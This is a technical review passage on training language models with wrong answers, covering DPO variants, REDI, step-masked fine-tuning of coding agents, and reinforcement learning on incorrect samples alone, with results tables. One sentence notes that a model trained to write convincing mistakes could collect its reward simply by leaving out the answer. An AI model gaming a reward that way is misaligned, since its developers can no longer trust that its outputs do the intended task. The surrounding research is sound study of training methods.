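Likra only chooses among the options on the test, and an answer's high score doesn't mean that a model would be likely to write it. Suppose some gibberish has a log-likelihood of −60 under the positive copy and −80 under the negative copy. Its score is +20, far above table salt's +1. No test offers gibberish as an option, but a system that searched all possible text for the highest score could find it. Hamdan and Yuret say that the two-copy design makes text hard to generate, and recommend using the design to evaluate answers.

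Likra also avoids squeezing and likelihood displacement, because neither copy receives a negative gradient. The negative copy is trained to imitate wrong answers, whereas DPO has to make the wrong answer less likely while keeping the right one likely, using a single set of parameters.

A model can also get a long solution wrong even if it ranks the correct token first at every step. Suppose a solution has 50 points where the model could go wrong, and the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.98 at each. It would rank the correct token above a wrong one in all 50 direct comparisons, but if it samples its tokens, it gets all 50 right only about 36% of the time. Hamdan and Yuret's results are good evidence that near-misses help a model recognize wrong answers, but much weaker evidence that penalizing near-misses stops it from writing them.

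### Training a model to be convincingly wrong

In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) tested plausible mistakes on models that write complete solutions. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate 7-billion-parameter model to produce wrong solutions that look right. A well-formatted solution with a wrong answer earned 1 point, plus bonuses based on scores from a reward model and a language-model judge. A correct solution earned only the judge's bonus, and a solution with broken formatting lost a point. Without the formatting rule, the model could produce wrong solutions just by leaving out the answer.

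The chosen answers are the target model's own correct solutions, and the rejected answers are the convincing wrong ones. Di and colleagues compared DPO on these pairs with DPO that used ordinary wrong solutions as the rejected answers, starting from models already trained with reinforcement learning. The averages below are the sum of the scores on five mathematics tests and two science tests, divided by seven. The published averages divide the same sum by eight.

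| Model | Reinforcement learning only | Then DPO, ordinary wrong solutions | Then DPO, convincing wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Ordinary wrong solutions lowered the average score for all three models, and convincing ones raised it by 0.3 to 0.6 points. The abstract's figure of 2.03 points matches the 7B model's lead over a version trained with SFT on wrong solutions, not its lead over reinforcement learning alone. The 7B model's largest mathematics gain was on AIME 2024, from 11.0% to 14.7%, which is about one more problem out of 30.

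The comparison with ordinary wrong solutions is also less reliable than it looks. After DPO on those solutions, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B both scored 21.21% on GPQA-Diamond, a four-option test where guessing would score about 25%. This suggests a problem more with the form of their answers than with their reasoning. Without GPQA-Diamond, Llama averages higher with ordinary wrong solutions, at 28.5 against 27.8.

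A separate experiment gives more direct evidence that plausibility matters. DPO with convincing wrong solutions raised the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's mathematics average from 33.3 to 34.5. When Di and colleagues trained the model that writes the mistakes without the reward model's score, the average was 32.3, lower than before DPO.

These solutions are nearly right in a different sense from RISE's edits. When a language model classified their errors, most were wrong facts, theorems or definitions in otherwise coherent arguments, while the errors in ordinary wrong solutions were mostly faulty logic. A convincing wrong solution can differ from the chosen solution in every sentence, so its value can't come from isolating a few tokens.

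### How wrong the rejected answer should be

*SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) varied the severity of the mistakes. A model first rewrites good answers from UltraFeedback to include factual mistakes, faulty logic or invented information. Training then uses KTO, a relative of DPO that needs answers labeled good or bad but not paired. The table shows percentage scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when the rewritten answers ranged from having a few errors (minor) to being almost entirely wrong (critical). TruthfulQA tests whether a model prefers true answers to common falsehoods.

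| Severity of errors | MATH | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Average of seven scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.2 | 72.5 | 42.4 | 64.3 |
| Minor | 57.3 | 64.4 | 49.8 | 66.4 |
| Moderate | 56.7 | 67.6 | 52.3 | 67.4 |
| Major | 56.6 | 70.8 | 55.6 | 68.5 |
| Critical | 53.3 | 62.1 | 45.7 | 64.4 |

Answers that were almost entirely wrong brought hardly any average gain, which agrees with the other studies. Those with the smallest errors gave the best results on MATH, by less than a point, but those with major errors did better on TruthfulQA and on average. On GSM8K, the model scored lower after training than before at every level of severity. Rao and colleagues conclude that the errors have to be recognizable, which implies that a wrong answer can be too close to correct to be useful.

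Qwen2.5-7B averaged 70.2 when trained with a mixture of the three types of error, compared with 65.7 when trained with KTO on UltraFeedback's own rejected answers. On MATH, rewriting without specifying a type of error did as well as the mixture (56.6% against 56.5%), much as in RISE.

Llama3-8B-Instruct got better at rating answers supplied by a test but worse at writing its own solutions to math and reasoning problems. Its average score rose from 57.3 to 60.9, but the whole gain came from the two TruthfulQA scores, which measure how the model rates supplied answers. The main one rose from 36.2% to 55.0%. MATH fell from 28.0% to 25.8%, GSM8K from 75.1% to 72.2%, and BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, from 68.5% to 62.9%. Coding, which also requires the model to write its own answers, improved from 75.5% to 79.5%.

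Inserted errors have also failed to teach models to correct their own mistakes. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* put artificial errors into models' reasoning and used SFT to train the models to notice and correct them. Performance did not improve significantly, even on simple artificial tasks. Models that caught one of their own errors often repeated it.

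## Failed reasoning traces and agent runs as training data

Long failed attempts accumulate without deliberate effort, unlike near-misses, which developers usually have to create. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before giving a wrong answer, and a coding agent may take dozens of actions before submitting a patch that fails the tests. In SWE-smith, a public collection of about 25,000 coding-agent runs, 61% failed. Rejection fine-tuning discards failed attempts, although many of their steps are sound. Researchers have tried penalising the whole attempt, imitating only its good steps, and imitating all of it.

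### One failed run under each method

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a website that leaves out the last page of search results. The code divides the number of results by ten and rounds down, so 25 results get two pages instead of three. The agent takes ten steps:

- *Steps 1 to 6*: It explores the code, reproduces the bug with a script that uses 25 results, and finds the faulty line.
- *Step 7*: It makes the line round down and then always add one page. This is the bad step, because 20 results now get three pages instead of two.
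- *Steps 8 to 10*: It reruns its script, which now passes, deletes the script and submits the patch.

The project's tests include a case with 20 results, so the run fails. The table shows how each method would directly change the probability of these steps.

| Method | Steps 1–6 | Step 7 (bad) | Steps 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection fine-tuning | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| DPO on a step-level pair | No net push | Lowers | Ignores |
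| REDI | Lowers | Lowers | Lowers |
| Step rejection fine-tuning | Raises | Ignores | Raises |
| SFT on the whole run | Raises | Raises | Raises |

The step-level pair is the most precise option, but the developer first has to find step 7, for instance with rollouts. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) looks for steps in failed runs where a different action would have led to success. The last three methods in the table avoid that search or reduce the work it takes.

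### Penalising the whole attempt

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, proposed reinforcement distillation (REDI), and published a revised version at the ACL conference in 2026. REDI has two stages. The first is ordinary SFT on 77,629 correct mathematical traces from a stronger model. The second uses 53,175 pairs, each with a correct and a failed trace for the same problem, and minimises

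$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REDI}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{|y^+|}+\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{|y^-|}\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a trace, so each term is an average per token. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\alpha=0$ the loss is the SFT loss on the correct trace, and at $\alpha=1$ the two terms have equal weight. Xu, Peng and colleagues use $\alpha=0.8$.

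They developed this loss after finding a trade-off in DPO. A large $\beta$ kept training stable but limited accuracy, while a small $\beta$ allowed higher accuracy but training could then collapse. When they matched the size of the first updates, accuracy on MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH) peaked at about 78.3% with $\beta=0.1$ and at 80.9% with $\beta=0.001$, before training collapsed in the latter case. After they tuned the learning rates, $\beta=0.001$ still gave higher accuracy than $\beta=0.01$ (82.3% compared with 81.2%).

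The length of the traces helps explain this. Suppose both traces in a pair have 5,000 tokens, and training has raised the average log-probability per token by 0.01 in the correct trace and lowered it by 0.01 in the failed one. Summed over all the tokens, these changes give a margin of 100. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO's weight on the pair has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.00005, so the pair has almost stopped affecting the model. At $\beta=0.001$, the weight is still 0.475.

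As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight becomes constant. Xu, Peng and colleagues show this for SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token. In the limit, its updates match those of the REDI loss with $\alpha=1$, if the developer raises the learning rate to compensate for the small $\beta$. But a constant weight no longer limits the penalty. At a high learning rate, the equal-weight version reached about 80.8% and then collapsed, and the probabilities of both correct and failed traces dropped sharply.

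Xu, Peng and colleagues use unequal weights to prevent this collapse, which they attribute to the side effects of penalties described by Razin and colleagues and by Ren and Sutherland. Reducing the penalty by a fifth let them keep the high learning rate without a collapse. The probabilities of both kinds of trace still fell steadily, but accuracy rose, so the displacement seems to have been harmless.

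Unequal weights also affect text that both traces share. If the correct and failed runs in the example had the same six opening steps and the same length, REDI would raise the probability of those steps with weight 1 and lower it with weight 0.8, for a small net increase. If the failed run were less than 80% as long as the correct one, the downward push per token would exceed the upward push, and the shared steps would become less likely. Most pairs share little text, though, so REDI penalises the good steps in the failed run along with the bad one.

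Xu, Peng and colleagues also offer a proof that training converges, but it assumes that the loss has a lowest value. The loss has no lowest value when $\alpha$ is above zero, because the log-probability of a failed trace can fall without limit. In practice, they train for one pass through the pairs, with a learning rate that declines to zero.

### How much the penalty added

The table shows percentage accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. The computing time covers both stages but not the tuning.

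| Training | GPU-hours | MATH-500 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 3 epochs | 64 | 76.7 | 41.9 |
| SFT, 5 epochs | 104 | 80.4 | 45.8 |
| SFT, 3 epochs, then DPO | 105 | 81.3 | 47.2 |
| SFT, 3 epochs, then SimPO | 103 | 81.1 | 47.2 |
| SFT, 3 epochs, then equal weights | 97 | 81.7 | 47.7 |
| SFT, 3 epochs, then REDI | 97 | 81.7 | 48.3 |
| SFT, 5 epochs, then REDI | 137 | 83.1 | 49.5 |

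REDI gained 6.4 points over its starting point, but SFT for five epochs instead of three would have gained 3.9 of them. Comparing runs with similar computing time is fairer, and there REDI leads SFT by 2.5 points and DPO leads SFT by 1.4. SFT had stopped improving the model at about five epochs, so training on the failed traces allowed further improvement. The best REDI model also scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (48.6), which its developers trained on 800,000 traces, about six times as many as REDI used.

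Varying $\alpha$ at a fixed learning rate gives further evidence that the penalty helps. With $\alpha=0.2$, accuracy on MATH-500 stayed near the SFT level. With $\alpha=0.5$ it peaked at about 79.8%, and with $\alpha=0.8$ it went higher. All three runs used the same correct traces, so the difference comes from how strongly the failed ones were penalised.

REDI's 1.1-point lead over DPO is less certain. Each average has a standard error of 0.3 or 0.4, which covers the randomness in sampling answers but not in training. Xu, Peng and colleagues also tuned every method on MATH-500, one of the five tests. The penalty did not narrow the range of problems the model could solve. Averaged over the five tests, pass@16 rose from 71.1% after three epochs of SFT to 73.5% with REDI and 73.6% with DPO. REDI lowered pass@16 on one test, a 2023 American school competition, from 86.7% to 81.9%.

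### Imitating the good steps

A developer who doesn't want to penalise nine good steps can imitate them instead. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, do this for coding agents at JetBrains Research. They give each step $a_t$ a weight $w_t$ in the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t} w_t\,\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid \text{task and all earlier steps})$$

Every step of a successful run gets a weight of 1. For a failed run, a critic (Claude Sonnet 4) reads the whole run in one call and labels each step. It is instructed to first imagine the shortest correct solution, then mark a step as good if it belongs to that solution, harmful if it leads away from it, and unnecessary if it does neither. Harmful steps get a weight of 0 and all others a weight of 1. Labelling 5,000 runs cost $660.

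A harmful step stays in the text that the model reads, so the model learns what to do after the mistake without learning to make it. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, JetBrains Research's June 2026 blog post presenting the method, mentions two alternatives: cutting the run off at the first mistake, which would lose any later recovery, and deleting the bad steps, which would create a sequence of events that never happened.

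Learning from the steps after a mistake has a drawback when those steps don't repair it. In the example, raising the probability of steps 8 to 10 trains the model to carry on and submit after a bad edit like step 7. A failed run usually contains at least one mistake the agent never corrected, so some of this will happen unless the critic also marks the later steps as harmful.

Slinko and colleagues sampled 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs from SWE-smith and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, with seven attempts at each issue. The table shows the percentage of issues solved. The score before training comes from another group's work.

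| Training data | Average | pass@7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | – |
| Failed runs, all steps | 28.5 | 42.3 |
| Failed runs, harmful steps masked | 29.7 | 43.2 |
| Successful and failed runs, all steps | 28.5 | 43.8 |
| Successful runs only (rejection fine-tuning) | 30.9 | 45.8 |
| Successful runs, plus failed runs with harmful steps masked | 32.2 | 45.8 |
| Both, with harmful steps masked throughout | 29.4 | 41.2 |

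Training on failed runs alone brought 90% of the improvement that training on successful runs did. JetBrains Research suggests that a student learns from a stronger model both which choices lead to success and how to reason and use the tools, and that failed runs also demonstrate the latter. This fits the earlier finding in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* that training on incorrect mathematical traces works almost as well as training on correct ones.

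Rejection fine-tuning, which trains only on successful runs, scored 30.9%. Adding unmasked failed runs lowered the score to 28.5%, but with the harmful steps masked, the score was 1.3 points higher than with rejection fine-tuning. Pass@7 was the same, 45.8%, so the model solved a similar number of issues at least once but solved them more consistently.

Slinko and colleagues labelled 444 steps by hand and found that the critic had identified only 28% of the harmful ones, and that 40% of the steps it labelled harmful were harmless. At that rate, it would miss step 7 in the example nearly three times out of four, and training would then raise the probability of all ten steps, as ordinary SFT does. A better critic might bring larger gains. Real failed runs also contain more mistakes than the example does. In the 20 runs they examined, up to 24% of steps were mistakes.

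The gain of 1.3 points is also close to the random variation between training runs. Slinko and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3, but models trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average. They repeated the training only for models trained solely on failed runs. Among these, both models with masking beat all three without it, which would happen about one time in ten if masking made no difference.

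The experiment also lacks a more important control, for the amount of data. The best model was trained on 10,000 runs, while the rejection fine-tuning baseline was trained on 5,000. SWE-smith has nearly 10,000 successful runs, so Slinko and colleagues could have nearly doubled the baseline's data without using any failed ones. The experiment shows that adding masked failed runs to 5,000 successful runs helps, but not that it helps as much as adding more runs that succeeded.

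Masking harmful steps in successful runs as well lowered the score by 2.8 points, although the critic had flagged only 4.1% of the steps in those runs. Some of the flagged steps may have contributed to the success. *SWE-Lego* (2026) uses a stricter test for errors and reports a gain of more than two points. It masks a step in a successful run only if the terminal returned an error message, and it ignores errors from reproducing a bug or running tests. A terminal error is stronger evidence of a mistake than a critic's judgment, but this test would miss step 7, which ran without an error.

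### Imitating the whole failed attempt

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, use no critic and train models to imitate entire traces. They had Qwen3-8B write reasoning traces for mathematics problems, then trained one copy of each student model on about 3,600 correct traces and another on about 3,600 failed ones, for 20 epochs. They tested both copies on mathematics and on general reasoning, which the training did not cover. The table shows average percentage accuracy.

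| Student | Mathematics, correct traces | Mathematics, failed traces | General, correct traces | General, failed traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

In mathematics, the two kinds of trace were about equally useful. In general reasoning, every student did better with failed traces, by 12 points on average. In the reverse experiment, the students were trained on questions from MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) and tested on mathematics. There, failed traces were better by only 2 points, and two of the five students showed no benefit.

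Tian and colleagues give a three-part explanation. Failed traces contain valid steps and more varied reasoning than correct ones, which tend to follow a few templates. Because of this variety, the model fits the failed traces more slowly and is less likely to learn shortcuts that work only in the training domain. It also explores more when it reasons, with entropy about 36% higher than that of a model trained on correct traces.

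They turn the second part into a method, GLOW, which gives more weight to traces whose loss fell least since the previous epoch, without checking whether they are correct. On a mixture of correct and failed traces, GLOW raised Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics average from 52.7% to 55.2% and its general average from 65.6% to 67.3%. If the benefit comes from traces the model learns slowly, a wrong answer may only indicate that a trace is hard to fit.

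### What would refute the explanation

The explanation depends on the failed traces containing many kinds of reasoning error, and the mathematics data may not. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 2,599 of the 3,660 failed traces (71%) as "Evaluation System", a name that suggests a problem with grading more than with reasoning. If so, many of these traces could be correct solutions that the checker rejected. A simple test would be to remove the traces in this category and train again. If varied errors cause the benefit, the benefit should remain.

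The comparison between the two training sets suggests the opposite. Only 23% of the failed MMLU traces fall into that category, and nearly half contain logical errors. If varied errors were the cause, the MMLU traces should have helped more, but they helped far less. The two sets also differ in subject and in the tests used after training, so the comparison casts doubt on that explanation but doesn't refute it.

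Answer format could also explain some of the gap. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing would score about 10%, but Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.5% before training, so it must often have failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read. For Qwen2.5-7B, the advantage of failed traces was 21 points on MMLU-Pro but only 3 on HeadQA, a set of medical exam questions. If models trained on correct mathematical traces fail to name an option more often than those trained on failed traces, much of the apparent difference in reasoning is due to format. Counting the unreadable answers from each model would show whether this is the case.

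Problem difficulty is another possible cause, because models fail more often on hard problems. Tian and colleagues balanced the number of correct and failed traces, but they don't describe matching them by problem. Their explanation would be doubtful if the gap disappeared once both sets covered the same problems, or if equally varied correct traces worked just as well.

### Wrong attempts in a larger dataset

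In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) came close to that last test. They asked whether SFT generalises worse than reinforcement learning only because it usually gets less data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on 17,391 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. They then built SFT datasets to match, first with 39,623 correct attempts and then with 98,641 wrong ones added. The SFT loss covered every step of the wrong attempts.

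Adding the wrong attempts improved the average score over 12 general reasoning tests. When the attempts came from the model trained by reinforcement learning, SFT on the full dataset reached 43.7%, about the same as reinforcement learning at 43.8%. Training for three epochs on the correct attempts alone took roughly as much computation but gave a lower score, so longer training doesn't explain the improvement.

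But the wrong attempts also added problems that the correct set did not include. Only about 10,000 of the 17,391 problems had a correct attempt during reinforcement learning. If each of the others had eight attempts, about 59,000 of the wrong attempts, or 60%, would come from these added problems. The gain could therefore come from the wider range of problems rather than from the attempts being wrong.

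In their most relevant test, Hou and colleagues replaced about 10,000 of the wrong attempts with new correct ones. The general reasoning average fell from 43.7% to 43.4%, a change within the standard error of 0.4 points. This suggests that wrong attempts are about as useful as correct ones for general reasoning, whereas Tian and colleagues' results imply that they are more useful. The test is weak because the researchers replaced only a tenth of the wrong attempts and did not repeat the training with other random seeds.

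Two language models graded samples of 10,000 wrong attempts and rated the steps correct or mostly correct in 82% and 91% of cases. Many of these attempts therefore resemble the ten-step example, where imitating everything reinforces far more good steps than bad ones. The source of the attempts mattered more than their correctness. When another model, Qwen3-14B, supplied the full dataset, the average score was only 36.7%. Format is a concern here too, since a smaller SFT dataset from Qwen3-14B gave a score of 1.1% on MMLU-Pro.

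Slinko and colleagues found that adding unmasked failed runs does harm, which may differ from these results because they tested the same kind of task that they trained on. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, correct traces were also slightly better within the training domain, by an average of 0.6 points for mathematics and 2.4 for general reasoning. Imitating mistakes may slightly reduce accuracy on tasks like those in training, while the extra variety helps on other tasks.

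None of these studies compares penalising failed attempts with imitating the same attempts, but REDI's loss would make that comparison easy. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 would train the model to imitate the failed trace as strongly as the correct one. Xu, Peng and colleagues tried only values from 0.2 to 1, which penalise the failed trace.

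## Reinforcement learning on incorrect samples alone

In reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new samples as it changes, whereas the training in the previous section used a fixed set of attempts. A checker gives each sample a reward, here 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and training raises the average reward. If every sample comes from the current model, correct and incorrect samples lead to the same update on average, so in theory a developer could train on either kind alone. Researchers have tried both, and the results vary widely with the model, the task and how often training reuses its samples.

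### The policy gradient and the baseline

The average reward on a prompt is the sum of each output's probability times its reward. Its gradient, called the policy gradient, is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The second step uses the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\nabla\log\pi$. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, estimates the average from a batch of samples. When the reward is 1 for correct samples and 0 for incorrect ones, the incorrect samples add nothing to the estimate, so the update is SFT on the correct samples that the model has just generated. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) treats rejection fine-tuning as a special case of REINFORCE.

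Incorrect samples enter the update when the developer subtracts a constant $b$, called the baseline, from every reward. Correct samples then have weight $1-b$ and incorrect ones have weight $-b$. The expected update stays the same, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

This holds for any baseline. At $b=0$ training uses only correct samples, and at $b=1$ it uses only incorrect ones. In the three-answer example from the first section, where only A is correct, these two baselines give the same result.

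| Sampled answer | How often | Push on logits of A, B, C, correct samples only | Push on logits of A, B, C, incorrect samples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | +0.7, −0.5, −0.2 | none |
| B | 0.50 | none | +0.3, −0.5, +0.2 |
| C | 0.20 | none | +0.3, +0.5, −0.8 |
| Average | | +0.21, −0.15, −0.06 | +0.21, −0.15, −0.06 |

As the first section showed, penalising B alone also makes C more likely. If training penalises B and C as often as the model produces them, these side effects cancel, and the result matches training the model to imitate A.

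Suppose now that a model makes 8 attempts at a problem and 2 are correct. The usual baseline is the average reward, 0.25, so each correct attempt has weight 0.75 and each incorrect one has weight −0.25. The total upward weight, 2 × 0.75, equals the total downward weight, 6 × 0.25. (Because each attempt also counts towards the average, the expected update is 7/8 of its former size, but its direction is the same.)

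The baseline does change the variance, meaning how much the update differs from one batch to the next. In the three-answer example, the variance of a single-sample update, summed over the three logits, is about 0.16 with correct samples only, about 0.32 with incorrect samples only, and about 0.08 with a baseline of 0.30. A lower variance lets the developer get a reliable update from fewer samples, which is the standard reason for including the incorrect ones.

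Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method that DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, adds one more step. As Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, define it, GRPO draws a group of $n$ attempts at each prompt and gives attempt $i$ the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For the 8 attempts, $s$ is 0.433, so the weights become 1.73 and −0.58. With one success in eight they are 2.65 and −0.38, and with seven successes they are 0.38 and −2.65. The rarer result always gets the stronger weight. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every reward equals the average and the prompt has no effect. GRPO applies an attempt's weight to all its tokens. It also clips the update, which limits how far repeated steps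 on one batch can move a token's probability.

### Samples from an older model

The baseline cancels on average only if the samples come from the current model. Developers often make several updates on one batch, or reuse attempts from earlier in training, because generating and checking attempts takes a lot of compute. The samples then come from an older version of the model, $\mu$, and the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over them is no longer zero. It is the direction in which SFT on *all* of the older model's outputs would move the current model. Subtracting a positive baseline therefore pushes the current model away from the older one.

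Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) gives the converse, that lowering the baseline amounts to adding imitation of the older model. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) argues that this imitation keeps the model close to outputs for which it has data.

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, work out where training ends if the samples never change and each output has its own logit. Suppose the older model writes a common correct solution with probability 0.30, a rare correct one with 0.10, and two wrong ones with 0.35 and 0.25. Its average reward is 0.40. Their formula gives these final probabilities:

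| Baseline | Common correct solution | Rare correct solution | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct samples only) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a higher baseline, the trained model produces a narrower range of solutions. When the baseline is above the average reward of 0.40, the outcome also depends on the model's initial probabilities. At a baseline of 1, where training uses only the old mistakes, a model that already strongly favors one wrong solution can end up writing nothing else. This happens because the penalty on a near-certain output is almost zero, while each penalty on the other wrong solution makes the favored one more likely.

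Arnal and colleagues conclude that off-policy training should emphasise correct samples, with a baseline somewhat below the average reward, and support this with experiments on Llama 8B and Qwen 3B. For the 8 attempts, lowering the baseline by 0.1 would give each correct attempt a weight of 0.85 and each incorrect one a weight of −0.15. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) writes Arnal and colleagues' method with the opposite sign, as a shift towards incorrect samples, which reverses the recommendation.

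Le Roux and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K with 16 sampled solutions per question and rewards of +1 and −1. Plain REINFORCE improved the model at first, but its outputs became overwhelmingly degenerate as it moved away from the model that had generated the samples. This happened because the loss has no lower bound.

The remedy, TOPR, leaves correct samples at full weight and multiplies the penalty on each incorrect one by $\min(1,\pi_\theta/\mu)$. If the current model is a tenth as likely as the old one to write a given wrong solution, the penalty is a tenth as strong. With this change, incorrect samples improved accuracy. Training on correct samples alone was stable but produced a substantially less accurate model, and accuracy was highest when correct samples had 10% to 20% of the total weight.

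The two findings are compatible, because Arnal and colleagues' method keeps penalising mistakes that the current model no longer makes, while TOPR's penalties for them fade. Le Roux and colleagues also tried keeping only one correct solution per problem and filling the rest of the batch with incorrect ones. Over several rounds, the model reached 79.6% on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% for ordinary sampling. The change helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where the model had few correct solutions to spare.

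### Only correct or only incorrect samples

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, by Zhu, Xia and colleagues, is the best-known comparison of training on correct samples alone with training on incorrect samples alone. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with 8 new attempts per problem. One version of the model learned only from its correct attempts and another only from its incorrect ones. The table shows the percentage of problems each version solved within 1, 8 or 256 attempts.

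| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@8 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, correct at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

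Training only on penalties for incorrect solutions raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, almost as much as GRPO did. The resulting model also solved as many problems in 256 attempts as the untrained model. The model trained only on correct samples was more accurate than the untrained model on a single attempt, but it solved fewer MATH problems when both had four or more attempts. The differences on AIME at 256 attempts are less reliable, because the test has 30 problems and the highest and lowest results differ by only four.

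Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its long reasoning mode switched off. Penalizing incorrect samples alone raised its MATH score to 94.0% with one attempt and 98.0% with 64, close to its scores with long reasoning switched on (94.5% and 97.8%). GRPO did equally well. Training on correct samples alone brought no improvement and lowered pass@k on two of the three tests. The model clearly had the ability already, so this experiment tests whether training can bring out an existing skill more than whether it can teach a new one.

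### Why training on correct samples narrows the answers

Zhu and colleagues explain the narrowing by how training changes token probabilities. Raising the probability of a token in a correct solution lowers the probability of every alternative at that position, including tokens that would have started other correct solutions. Penalizing a token in a wrong solution makes the alternatives more likely. The penalty is weak on tokens to which the model already gives a very high probability, such as those set by ordinary grammar, so it does little damage to general language skills.

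That explanation is incomplete, because these effects balance out on average, as in the three-answer table. In the paper's notation, one loss is the total probability of incorrect outputs and the other is minus the total probability of correct ones. The two differ only by a constant, so their exact gradients are identical. The difference in results must come from the limited number of samples, from repeated updates on each batch, or from details such as dividing by a solution's length.

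Once the model has mastered a problem, training on a limited number of correct samples can be enough to narrow the range of solutions it writes. Suppose it writes two correct solutions with probability 0.5 each and never fails. Training on incorrect samples then makes no update, which Zhu and colleagues count among its advantages. Training on correct samples still raises the probability of whichever solution the model wrote. With one sample and a step of size 1, that probability goes from 0.50 to 0.73. The next sample may push the other way, but over many updates, chance tends to leave the model strongly favoring one of the two. GRPO avoids this particular drift because a group with no failures produces no update.

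Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates when they trained on penalties alone. Keeping the correct samples at one-tenth weight, as in the last row of the table, prevented the decline.

### Where penalties alone fail

Zhu and colleagues used models that were already good at mathematics. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, repeated the comparison on tasks the models could hardly do. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips prompts whose attempts all have the same result, and removed either the correct or the incorrect samples from the update. They trained separate models for mathematics and logic puzzles, each for 300 steps. SynLogic is a collection of 35 types of artificial puzzles, and BBH is the set of hard reasoning tasks mentioned earlier. The figures are percentage accuracies.

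| Model and test | Before training | Both kinds | Correct only | Incorrect only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 24.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BBH | 38.6 | 49.1 | 43.3 | 34.2 |

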